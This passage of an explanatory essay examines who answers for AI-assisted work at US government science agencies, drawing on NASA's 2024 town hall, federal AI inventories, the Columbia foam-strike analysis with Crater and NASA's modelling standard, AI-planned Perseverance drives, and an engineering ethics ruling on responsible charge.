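# Human accountability for AI-assisted work in government science agencies

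## What it means to answer for work that AI helped produce

Staff at government science agencies produce reports, maps, datasets, computer code, designs and recommendations. Since late 2022, many of them have had access to generative AI, software that produces new text, code or images from patterns learned in training data. The agencies generally let staff use such tools, within limits, as long as a person answers for the result. NASA gave its workforce a short version of that rule on 22 May 2024, at a town hall on AI in its Washington headquarters. Administrator Bill Nelson and his deputy, Pam Melroy, hosted the event, and the speakers included David Salvagnini, whom NASA had announced as its first Chief AI Officer the week before (NASA, 2024).

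Wall (2024) reported in *Safety first* that Salvagnini told the staff, "The AI is not accountable for the outcome. The person is; the human is." He did not object to employees using AI to help make a work product (anything an employee produces as part of the job), as long as they understood "its capabilities and limitations". Payload's *NASA Stresses Responsible Use of AI In Town Hall* recorded a blunter line: "We're not outsourcing our thinking to the AI."

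His illustration came from weather forecasting. Forecasters who model a hurricane show several possible tracks, because they know the limits of their data, and then use their judgment. A hurricane model starts from atmospheric measurements, which are sparse over open ocean, and small errors at the start can grow over a few days into very different landfalls. So forecasters run several models, or one model many times from slightly different starting points. The closer together the tracks stay, the more confidence they justify. The forecaster then decides what to tell the public and has to defend that decision if the storm goes elsewhere.

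The comparison with hurricane models makes generative AI's errors seem a little easier to estimate than they are. Forecasters can test their models on decades of past storms, so they know roughly how wrong a three-day track tends to be, and their charts show the spread. A chatbot typically returns one answer in fluent prose, with no spread, and quite possibly nobody has tested it on the kind of question at hand. An official who wants to use a chatbot the way forecasters use a hurricane model has to find out its error rate some other way.

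### What accountability consists of

The accountable official is the person who has to explain the work, correct it if it is wrong, and bear the consequences. Explaining the work means being able to tell a critic where the figures came from and why the analysis used one method over another. Correcting it includes warning anyone who has already relied on the mistake. The consequences range from an embarrassing retraction to losing the authority to sign or losing a job.

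A chatbot can draft an explanation and rewrite a faulty paragraph, but it has no job, salary or reputation to lose. When an ordinary database query gives an odd result, an administrator can trace the logic step by step. An AI system's reasoning may be difficult to explain or even reproduce, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out, and that complicates any later audit.

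Accountability is different from authorship. Agency heads answer every day for texts they did not write. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how two research funders have dealt with both. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, set a rule about authorship when it announced that it would not count applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work. The National Science Foundation encouraged investigators to disclose their use of AI and emphasized their responsibility for originality and for accuracy, which is required no matter who did the writing.

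An official can be answerable for an error without having caused it. If a chatbot inserts a nonexistent study into a drought assessment, the model produced the error, and perhaps the vendor's training choices made it likely, but the official who released the assessment still owes the public an explanation and a correction. That holds even if the official made every reasonable check, though a fair agency would then impose lighter consequences.

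Legal liability is narrower still. Someone harmed by a federal report would generally have to sue the United States rather than the employee who wrote it, because the Westfall Act of 1988 shields federal employees from most personal damages claims over negligence on the job. The claim against the government often fails too, because the law exempts many discretionary decisions. So an official can be fully accountable to the agency, Congress and the public without owing anyone damages.

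Several people usually handle a work product before it is released. The drafter writes it or prompts an AI tool to write it. A reviewer, ideally someone who did not help draft it, examines it. An approving official with delegated authority releases it in the agency's name. The agency head answers for the institution, including for whether staff had the time and training to do the job properly. These people cannot all answer the same questions. The drafter can say which prompt and sources were used, while the approving official mostly has to show good reason for relying on the review. The arrangement fails when the drafter leaves the citations for the reviewer to check and the reviewer assumes the drafter has already checked them.

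A vendor can answer for how it built and tested an AI model, but a hydrologist has to answer for the decision to use that model on a particular river. In Aerospace America's summer 2024 interview, *David Salvagnini, NASA's chief AI officer*, Salvagnini spoke of "shared responsibility" with contractors: they test the systems they build, and NASA has to be satisfied with the results. He was less comfortable with suppliers of everyday software who announce that their next update will contain AI, because NASA then has to work out how to verify what they have done. Brookings found that contractors had built or helped to build around 63% of the roughly 1,600 federal AI uses with 2025 records of how the system was developed, and 72% of those in full deployment.

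One objection to a rule like Salvagnini's is that it only assigns the risk to someone. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this from the public lists in which federal agencies describe their uses of AI. A close reading of the entries on the most consequential uses found that agencies often named who could review or correct an output but rarely explained how those people weighed it against other evidence. Some entries said only that known errors went to a "manual resolution queue". The 2025 questionnaire also dropped an earlier question on whether a system could act without direct human involvement. Readers of the lists can therefore often learn that a person is responsible, but not what that person does. The study relied on agencies' own descriptions and did not observe offices at work, so actual practice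 may be better or worse.

### Knowing the tool and checking the output

In the interview with Aerospace America, Salvagnini divided his instruction into two duties. The employee first has to choose a tool that suits the task, "so you're not using a hammer where a wrench is appropriate". After using it, the employee has to confirm that the output is accurate, which for Salvagnini included understanding, at least roughly, the data or the method behind it.

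Two technical terms keep these apart. *Validation* means testing a tool against reality to learn whether it is good enough for a stated use, and the conditions that the tests covered are the tool's tested range. *Verification* means checking that a particular output is what it claims to be, for instance that a cited study exists and contains the finding. (Salvagnini used "validate" for the checking of single outputs, as many people do.)

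A geologist might ask a chatbot for a one-page summary of what is known about a contaminated aquifer. She checks the draft line by line and finds that every study exists and supports the sentence that cites it. But the summary is wrong, because the model was trained on text from before last year's sampling campaign, which overturned earlier findings, and its web search was switched off. Her check couldn't reveal the omission because it covered only what was on the page. If she had understood the tool, she would have known to look for newer work.

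Suppose she does know all this. She uploads last year's study herself and picks a tool with a good record on summaries. This time the tool changes micrograms to milligrams in the draft. General knowledge about the tool wouldn't reveal that error, but she could catch it in a minute by comparing the number with the source.

Agencies have trouble with the first duty. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at twelve agencies for *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Defense Department and NASA officials said that some users lack the expertise to understand how a generative system produces its results, and can come away with a false sense of certainty. Energy Department officials said they struggled to keep their policies current on what the technology can and cannot do. Field scientists working to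 deadlines presumably find it even harder to keep up.

Reported training is patchy as well. Federal memoranda set extra duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. For such uses, the 2025 inventory included a question about whether operators had received sufficient training. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established training for only 18.1% of these uses. The figure is low partly because the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, left the question blank every time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the second duty harder to meet.

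### How a language model produces text, including false text

The chatbots in question run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, an LLM computes a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings. Developers adjust these in training, first so that the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, and later so that its answers score well with human raters or on automatic tests.

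No step in that loop requires the program to look anything up. Where the training text repeats a fact thousands of times, the most likely continuation is usually true. For a fact that appears once or twice, such as who wrote a 1994 report on a single aquifer, the model has learned the form of a citation far better than the content. It can combine surnames, a year, a sensible title and a real journal into a reference to an article that does not exist. People call such plausible but false output a hallucination. Scoring can make the problem worse, because if a test gives points only for right answers, a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" cannot. Training toward such tests therefore favours guessing.

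Newer models invent fewer references than 2023 models did, particularly when they can search the web. But small error rates add up over a long document. If, for illustration, each of 40 citations had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one bad citation would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

The same prompt can give different answers because the software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If "rose" has a probability of 0.6 and "fell" 0.4, about four runs in ten continue from "fell", and the rest of the paragraph builds on that word. Developers can reduce the randomness, but small differences may remain because of rounding in the hardware or a vendor's update to the model. An official who has to explain a work product a year later therefore cannot rely on the old prompt to reproduce it, and would do better to keep the original output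 with the date and model version. Running a prompt several times and comparing the answers is still useful, and is the closest equivalent to a spread of hurricane tracks, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

A model's *training cut-off* is the date its training text ends. The model has no information about a later earthquake, dataset or retraction unless the user supplies it or the tool retrieves it. Readers cannot tell from the wording that an answer is out of date.

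Supplying the source documents makes invented facts rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The user uploads a report, or the tool searches a collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, so the model's predictions build directly on the relevant evidence. But the search may fetch the wrong passage or miss the right one, and the model may merge two studies or fill a gap in the document from its training. The errors that remain also tend to be harder to catch. Searching for a citation is enough to reveal that a study doesn't exist, but a reader has to open a real study to discover that it doesn't support the claim attached to it.

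### Why a chatbot is not a junior colleague

It is tempting to say that none of this is new, since managers have always answered for work that somebody else drafted. That is partly right, and it is a reason to think the rule workable. But a manager who relies on a junior colleague relies on more than the draft. She can ask where a number came from, and the colleague can report what he actually did: which file he opened, whom he phoned. A chatbot asked the same question produces more text by the same process as before, and the account of its sources can be as invented as the original claim. (Some tools keep a log of searches and opened pages. The log is worth much more than the chatbot's description of its own work.)

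The colleague also has something to lose. He expects the questions and knows that a made-up reference could end his career, so he does some of the checking before the manager sees the draft. An agency can discipline or retrain him. It can stop using a chatbot or complain to the vendor, but neither gives the software a reason to be careful with the next draft. A manager also learns over the years what a particular colleague is bad at, while a chatbot's weaknesses differ from a person's (it may handle a hard derivation and then misquote a table) and may change with the next update. When a chatbot writes the draft, the manager answers for it alone instead of with a colleague, and she has to do the checking he would have done.

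### How much federal agencies use generative AI

Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. GAO counted the generative AI entries in eleven agencies' inventories and asked the agencies to confirm its reading. It found 32 in 2023 and 282 in 2024. More than half of the 282 were still ideas or were being bought or developed. About 61% concerned internal support work such as improving written communications and summarizing reports.

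The inventories have grown since then. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects them, finished the consolidated list for 2025 in April 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI uses, whole inventory (Das and colleagues) | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| All AI uses, 11 agencies (GAO) | 571 | 1,110 | not covered |
| Generative AI uses, 11 agencies (GAO) | 32 | 282 | not covered |

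The total rose by 69% from 2024 to 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave 105% because it started from an earlier 2024 count of 1,757. The 3,611 entries cover every kind of AI, including image recognition and older statistical methods, so they do not update GAO's figure of 282. The 2025 list does show where generative AI is concentrated. Das and colleagues found it in 58.2% of the entries on information technology and 57.8% of those on human resources, while older machine-learning methods accounted for 70.2% of those on science.

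NASA's entries show how much the counts depend on reporting rules. It was the only one of GAO's eleven agencies to list no generative AI in 2024, although Salvagnini told Aerospace America that summer about pilots that might include drafting financial reports from new numbers. The agency's entries for all AI then rose from 18 to 425 in a year. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had begun to list research and development projects it had previously left out.

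Everyday drafting is the hardest part to count. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows an agency to report twenty common tasks collectively, including first drafts of documents, summaries of long reports and computer code, so an agency where thousands of people write with a chatbot can report this by ticking one box. In 2025, 86.7% of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports, up from 39.0% a year earlier, though Das and colleagues caution that some of the rise comes from the simpler form. The guidance also exempts most AI that agencies use to carry out basic or applied research, so a government scientist's use of a chatbot to draft a journal article may well not be counted in the 3,611.

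## Two NASA cases of relying on a model: Columbia in 2003 and the Mars drives of 2025

NASA's duty to know a tool's capabilities and limitations predates generative AI. In January 2003 the agency and its contractors had to judge whether a piece of foam had crippled the space shuttle Columbia. They used a program called Crater to assess debris hundreds of times larger than anything in its tests, and concluded that the shuttle could land safely. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Crater was a single formula with seven inputs and contained no AI, so the failure could not be blamed on an opaque algorithm.

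In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) drove the Perseverance rover across Mars along routes that a generative AI model had planned, and the drives went well. Between Columbia in 2003 and these drives, NASA wrote an engineering standard that explains what knowing a model's limits involves, in far more detail than Salvagnini could at his town hall.

### The foam strike and the Crater program

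About 81 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam came off Columbia's external fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Photo analysts noticed the strike on film the next day. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit or what damage it had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the following two weeks almost hour by hour.

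Two materials protected that part of the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. Brittle tiles covered the underside, and panels of a hard composite called reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) formed the wing's leading edge. Analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, worked through a holiday weekend and estimated that the foam measured either 20 × 20 × 2 inches or 20 × 16 × 6 inches. They put its speed at about 750 feet per second (230 metres per second) and its angle of impact at less than 20 degrees. These estimates later proved very accurate. The analysts then used Crater to estimate how deep such an object would dig into a tile.

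Crater descended from a 1966 formula for micrometeoroid damage in the Apollo program. Engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985, and mostly used it on launch days to check whether ice falling off the tank was a threat. It gives the penetration depth p:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (Sₜ^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

L and d are the length and diameter of the projectile, ρₚ is its density, and V is its impact speed. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and Sₜ and ρₜ are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments rather than a physical law, so the formula can be trusted only for impacts that resemble those experiments.

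In the experiments, engineers fired or dropped projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, slightly larger than a golf ball, at single tiles and never at groups of tiles as installed on the shuttle. They tested nothing larger because they did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle. The Board's best estimate of the foam's volume was 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), or 400 times that of the largest test projectile. The larger of the two weekend estimates was 640 times that of the projectile.

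| | Tested or applicable range | Foam that hit Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter (d) | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter (L/d) | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (ρₚ) | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed (V) | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

An analyst who checked only the speed, density and proportions, three of these five rows, would have found nothing wrong. The arithmetic also works for a diameter of 6 inches just as it does for 2, with the predicted depth growing with the diameter for a projectile of given proportions. Crater would therefore return a number for a block of foam as well as for a chip of ice.

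Boeing had certified the engineer who ran Crater that weekend, and senior staff in Houston had provided formal training. But the engineer had used the program only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam. Boeing's more experienced engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had performed or overseen every earlier Crater analysis. They were best placed to discuss those reservations, but the Houston engineer did not consult them. Boeing finished moving the work to Houston the same month, and Columbia's flight was the first without direct involvement from Huntington Beach. The Board's interviews suggested that the Houston training was good, so a fuller course would probably not have helped much.

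### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

Crater predicted that the foam would dig deeper than the tile was thick. Taken literally, the result meant hot gas could reach the shuttle's aluminium frame and burn through it. The Debris Assessment Team, made up of engineers from NASA, Boeing and the shuttle contractor United Space Alliance, discounted the prediction for two reasons. In the small-projectile tests, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers regarded it as a "conservative" tool. The formula also left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the material above it, and the team expected that layer to stop the foam.

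Both reasons rested on real knowledge of the tool, so the case poses a problem for a rule that tells officials to know a tool's limitations. The engineers knew two of Crater's limitations and used them to dismiss an alarming result. But they had learned about its errors from objects the size of a golf ball. Outside the tested range, the Board wrote, Crater's precision was unknown, so it might have predicted too little damage instead of too much. The team assumed, without any supporting theory or experiment, that Crater would also overpredict damage for something 400 times larger. They also had no experience of debris that size hitting the dense layer.

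For the RCC panels, the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch across. The formula predicted that a projectile hitting at more than 15 degrees would penetrate. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths produced one scenario in which it hit the leading edge, at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam, being less dense than ice, would not penetrate at angles of up to 21 degrees, exactly the angle in that scenario. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody ran another analysis of the RCC.

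The investigators concluded that the foam had critically damaged the wing's leading edge and that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage, according to the findings that Spaceflight Now reproduced. Even a perfect calculation of tile damage would not have assessed the damage to the leading edge.

More sophisticated structural codes could handle larger projectiles, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because fitting them to test data took too long. Photographing the shuttle in orbit would have been quicker. Everyone on the Debris Assessment Team supported asking the military for images, and the Board counted three requests from engineers and managers. Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions during the flight. On 22 January she asked several managers whether they had a formal requirement for images, heard that they did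 not, and stopped the effort. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and has since said publicly that she did not know it wanted images. To get them, the team now had to show that the damage was serious, which it could not determine without images.

### How the caveats dropped out

On 24 January, members of the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support group for the flight. The slides covered five damage scenarios, with a sixth still unfinished. The presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit, and that they were applying Crater to debris 640 times larger than the standard in Boeing's database. They concluded that their limited analysis did not show a "safety-of-flight issue", NASA's term for a danger to the vehicle or its crew. The Board thought the slides were so poorly constructed that they played down the main assumptions and uncertainties.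 The briefing dealt mostly with tiles and hardly at all with the leading edge.

An hour later McCormack summarized the briefing for Ham's team from memory or notes, without the slides. The foam was the meeting's third topic, and another official had already mentioned telling the crew that there were no concerns. McCormack called Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool". Then, "jumping to the conclusion of all that", he said that the tiles might have significant damage but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through.

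He told the managers that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle, but in the transcript he says nothing about Crater's tested range. His listeners could reasonably have concluded that an approved program had run on uncertain inputs. They had no way to tell that the program itself was the larger source of doubt.

Ham then restated the conclusion more firmly, as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission". Nobody asked a technical question or requested a written analysis. The official minutes, which Ham signed, did not mention the foam.

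On 26 January Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, wrote that the managers had probably been left thinking all the work was finished. McCormack told Ham the next day that the analysis had continued and the conclusion was unchanged, which corrected her understanding of the schedule but not of the tool.

The Board also held managers responsible. They believed before the flight that foam was harmless, and they required the team to prove that the shuttle was unsafe rather than that it was safe. The Board said they should have demanded a range of uncertainty and asked more questions when they didn't get one. The person who ran Crater had doubts about it, and the team knew how far it was being used beyond the conditions it had been tested for, but the people with authority to act knew neither of these things.

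### What NASA now requires of a model

NASA began drafting rules for models and simulations after the Columbia accident. It issued an interim version in 2006 and the first full edition in 2008, although five of the agency's ten centres did not concur with the standard's adoption, according to slides from NASA (2010). NASA revised the standard in 2016 and again in March 2024. The latest edition is the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), or NASA-STD-7009B, and a draft handbook from NASA (2026) explains how to apply it.

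The standard contains 43 requirements, most of them about keeping records. It calls the tested range the *domain of validation*. It uses "verification" to mean confirming that the program does what its design specifies, a more specialized sense than the everyday checking of an output.

The developers must record the model's intended use, its simplifications and their consequences, its domain of validation, the uses they consider permissible, and the limits beyond which it stops working properly. These limits can be much wider than the domain of validation, so a model can produce results between the two that nobody has compared with reality. Crater's result for the foam was one of these. NASA allows such extrapolation, but anyone who does it must attach a warning to the results, naming the limit, stating how far it was exceeded, and assessing how this affects the answer.

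Users must compare the proposed use with the permissible ones, and record the uncertainties in the inputs and results and how they estimated them. The standard does not require technical reviews or sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs to see which ones most affect the results. It only requires a record of any that take place, which seems lenient.

How strictly these requirements apply depends on the decision. The standard suggests a grid with five levels of consequence, from negligible to catastrophic, and five levels of model influence on the decision. Influence is "controlling" when there is no other information and "negligible" when there are ample observations of the real system. Programs can adapt the requirements with approval from NASA's technical authorities.

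The first of two sets of credibility ratings covers how well the developers built the model. It has five factors: the origin and quality of the model's data, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the development work. The suggested scale runs from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. For validation, a 4 means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system, over its full range of operation and in its real environment. A factor has to meet every condition for a level to receive that rating.

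The second set covers a particular use of the model and has six factors:

- whether the use is permissible;
- the origin of the inputs;
- the uncertainty of the results;
- how stable the results are when the inputs change slightly;
- technical review of the analysis;
- management of the analysis.

NASA advises against combining the factors into one score, since good project management cannot make up for missing tests. The standard sets no pass mark, so each project chooses its own thresholds and reports where the model falls short. The original edition, as quoted in the NASA slides, says the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale is used to rate the evidence, and the decision maker then judges whether the model is credible.

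That decision maker must receive a good deal more than a result. Under the current edition, a report has to include:

- an estimate of the uncertainty and how the analysts obtained it, or a clear statement that they have no estimate;
- explicit warnings about violated assumptions, exceeded limits, known defects and unfavourable assessments of the use, each with at least a rough idea of its effect;
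- the ratings on both sets of factors, and the findings of any technical reviews;
- the education, training and experience of the people who developed and used the model;
- the risks of relying on the results and the reasons for accepting those risks.

The standard was written in response to the Columbia accident, so it is strange that it lists dissenting technical opinions under its recommendations instead of its requirements.

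### Crater on NASA's scale

The levels in the table below are an illustrative, unofficial reading of the accident investigators' evidence. A wrong answer could kill the crew, so the consequence was catastrophic. The engineers had some damage records from earlier foam strikes but no pictures of the wing and no approved alternative to Crater, so the model's influence was at least moderate. That combination falls in the red zone of the grid, where NASA regards a model as a clear candidate for every requirement in the standard.

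| Development factor | For small debris | For the Columbia foam | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 or 2 | 0 | Tests from 1978 to 1999, none above 3 cubic inches |
| Verification | open | open | Depends on Boeing's records of testing the program |
| Validation | 2 | 0 | Impacts on single tiles, none with large debris |
| Technical review | 1, perhaps higher | 0 | Certification covered a very limited set of impacts |
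| Management | open | open | Depends on Boeing's records of maintaining the program |

On validation, level 2 requires the main outputs to compare well with data from a sufficiently similar system. Single tiles in a laboratory are similar enough to tiles on a wing, though one could argue for a 1 because the formula overestimated the damage. Crater was a respectable tool for its intended use, but it is hard to see how its use on the foam that weekend could score above 0, because no evidence supported it.

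The analysis was uneven. The estimates of the foam's size and speed were very good, though its point of impact remained unknown. The engineers considered several sizes and impact points, which showed how much the answer depended on those inputs, but varying the inputs could not reveal an error in the formula. In the 7:00 briefing, they described the uncertainty without giving a range. Huntington Beach was the most natural source of peer review (examination by qualified people who did not produce the work), but Boeing's Houston office did not ask for it.

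Under the present rules, the results would have needed a warning that the debris was outside the tested range, with 400 to 640 times the volume of the largest test and three times the diameter limit, and that the size and direction of the error were unknown. The section on qualifications would have included the analyst's experience with the program, which he or she had used twice before. Any manager could have understood both statements quickly without knowing anything about tiles.

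It is less certain that they would have changed the decision. McCormack heard about the 640-fold difference and left it out. A written warning attached to the result is harder to lose than a spoken remark, so the rule would probably have helped there. But an analyst could satisfy the rule by warning McCormack, and the next summary could still omit the warning. A standard also cannot make a manager question an answer she already expects.

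It is also unclear how much of the standard would cover a chatbot. NASA defines a model as a description or representation of a system or process, which fits Crater better than it fits software that drafts a memo. The passage on commercial packages does apply well to generative AI. When a project builds on such a package, NASA wants evidence for both the package and the project's own work on top of it, and notes that the package sometimes receives too little attention. With generative AI, the package produces most of the output, and the agency often knows little about the data used to train it.

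### How Claude planned two drives on Mars

Perseverance has been on Mars since February 2021. JPL, which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA, operates the rover, and NASA's modelling standard applies to JPL only as far as its contract specifies. The main public sources on the AI-planned drives are two announcements, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Anthropic developed the model and has an interest in its success.

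Nobody can steer a Mars rover live, because a signal takes around twenty minutes to arrive. For 28 years, human drivers have studied the terrain and marked out waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions. They usually place these no more than 100 metres apart. Mistakes can be permanent. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

According to JPL, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) did this planning instead for the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. It analyzed high-resolution pictures from a camera orbiting Mars and slope data from digital elevation models, which map the height of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

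According to Anthropic, engineers first gave Claude Code, the company's programming tool, data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built a path from ten-metre segments and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a special-purpose language for Mars rovers. It also critiqued and revised its own waypoints. A second pass like this can catch mistakes such as a segment that crosses a boulder field the model has already identified. But both passes used the same overhead images, so neither could find a hazard that those images did not show.

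The engineers next ran the commands through a simulation that JPL calls a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover. JPL states that the team verified over 500,000 telemetry variables (measurements a spacecraft sends home about itself) to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic gives the same figure and adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

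Then the engineers reviewed the plans. According to Anthropic, the only source for the details, they made minor changes. At one point the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Claude had not seen the ground-level camera images, which showed the ripples more clearly, and the rover drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. Between waypoints it could rely on AutoNav, its own system for steering around obstacles, which has only the rover's view of the ground and cannot plan far ahead. In describing an image from the second drive, NASA mentioned seven waypoints and an actual track very close to the planned one.

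The two announcements are not fully consistent. JPL credits AI with a safe route "without the input of human route planners", which may refer only to Claude's draft, but it does not mention that the drivers changed the plan. JPL also writes that the AI used the same images and data as human planners, while Anthropic reports that human planners also use images from the rover's own cameras. It is odd that the company promoting the AI, and not the agency, disclosed the drivers' correction, since that correction is the best public evidence of what the accountable humans did.

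Neither announcement includes the number of drafts the engineers rejected or a comparison with human routes over the same ground. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that Claude will halve planning time. Two successful drives are also weak evidence of reliability. If each drive were an independent trial, two successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 78%, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. That range would apply to the route after the drivers had changed it, with AutoNav as a backstop, and not to Claude's route alone.

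### What the simulation could check

The simulation was a good check on the commands because it did not depend on Claude's judgment. A language model can produce a command that looks right but does something else. The digital twin calculates what the rover would do with that command, so an engineer can see if it would turn the wrong way or end up ten metres from its waypoint. This is a much better test than asking the model whether its commands are correct. Most users of AI in government lack such a test, because tasks like literature reviews have no digital twin.

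The simulation's ability to reveal hazards depended on its terrain data. If a rock or a patch of soft sand is missing from the data, the virtual rover will drive over the spot without trouble. Neither announcement specifies which terrain data the engineers used. If the data came from the same orbital survey that Claude had, neither Claude nor the simulation could have detected a hazard missing from that survey. The 500,000 variables are quantities in the simulation, and adding more of them would not reveal a sand ripple missing from the terrain data.

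The drivers added images from the ground as a second source of evidence and judged how close to the ripples the wheels could safely go. That judgment is difficult to automate completely because a photograph does not directly show how soft the ripples are, and a driver has to weigh the risk of getting stuck against the drawbacks of a longer route.

The digital twin is also a model, so questions about its tested range apply to it too. Its range was much better tested than Crater's. Perseverance's team uses it every day, and after each drive the engineers can compare the predicted position with the actual one. Crater's users had no comparable results for large debris before Columbia's final flight.

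### Comparing the two cases

| | Crater, January 2003 | Claude, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested range | Documented; the debris was 400 times larger by volume | Neither announcement states one |
| People using the tool | An analyst with two earlier uses; no advice from senior analysts | Engineers with years of rover data; rover drivers reviewed the route |
| Independent check | None of the tool's result; managers stopped the request for images | Simulation, ground-level images, and AutoNav during the drive |
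| What reached the decider | A conclusion and some doubt about the inputs, but no warning about the tool | The approver is unnamed; the drivers had the route and the images in front of them |

Claude looks riskier in the first row alone, because Crater's developers had written down exactly where their evidence ended and the announcements contain nothing similar for Claude as a route planner. JPL made up for that by checking the output. Engineers can inspect, simulate and correct a route before the rover moves, but the only direct check on a predicted depth of damage is to look at the wing. An official who cannot check an output has to rely on knowledge of the tool, and in 2003 that knowledge did not extend to large debris.

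In both cases, an image from another viewpoint could supply information the model lacked. The rover drivers already had one. The shuttle engineers asked for one, could not describe the need in the way their managers wanted, and went back to refining the calculation. An agency that tells people to verify a tool's output also has to give them access to what they need to do so.

The distance between the expert and the decision also matters. The rover drivers could change the route themselves, which comes close to what engineers call responsible charge, meaning direct control and personal supervision of the work they sign. The engineer who had doubts about Crater was two briefings away from Ham. Each briefing summarized the analysis more briefly than the last, and the caveat about the tool was the part outsiders were least able to appreciate.

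The comparison somewhat favors the Mars drives. Because they succeeded, they led to press releases rather than an exhaustive public inquiry like the one that followed the Columbia disaster. Such an inquiry might also find awkward briefings about the December drives. The stakes were also much lower on Mars, because nobody was aboard Perseverance and the drivers could have postponed a doubtful route without much harm.

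JPL wants to use AI for longer drives. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the Perseverance team, told JPL that generative AI and other tools would one day help rovers manage drives of a kilometre or more "while minimizing operator workload". The drivers improved Claude's route in December because they had ground-level pictures of the ripples. A rover's cameras show only the ground near where it has been, so they would miss much of a route several kilometres long. The drivers would then have to judge more of the plan from the same orbital images as the AI, or leave more hazards to AutoNav.

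## The engineering ethics ruling on AI-drafted designs

American engineering law requires anyone who signs a design to have responsible charge of it, the kind of control the rover drivers had over Claude's route. State licensing boards applied this rule to paper drawings long before software could produce them. In 2025 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, released an ethics opinion that applies it to AI. The opinion concerns an engineer who has lost a trusted reviewer and lets software write the first draft. The engineer works for a private client, but many agency scientists would recognize the situation.

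### What a seal certifies

American states license engineers, and a licensed engineer has a personal seal for drawings, specifications and reports. According to NSPE, a signature and seal mean that the engineer prepared the work or directly controlled or personally supervised it, believes it meets customary standards, and considers it fit for the code official to review. An engineer who seals a document takes legal responsibility for it. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, the engineer is also expected to have made the decisions on "technical matters of policy and design".

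In its position statement on responsible charge, NSPE wants the engineer to be active in the work "from conception to completion". Other people may make engineering decisions if the engineer supervises them. But an engineer who only reviews the finished drawings, without taking part in the design, is not in responsible charge. This is awkward for AI-assisted design, because the obvious way to use AI is to ask for a draft and then review it.

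North Carolina's licensing board amended its own rule on the subject (NCBELS, 2024). The new text drops the word "employee" and requires "full professional knowledge of and control" over the work. That wording applies about as well to a draft from software as to one from a junior engineer.

### Drafts by subordinates and by software

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has debated engineers' responsibility for work drafted by others since at least the 1980s. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans that his staff had drawn. He helped set the design requirements and answered technical questions, but he had too many projects to check each plan in detail and trusted the people he had hired. The Board found this unethical, reading "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to do all the work personally.

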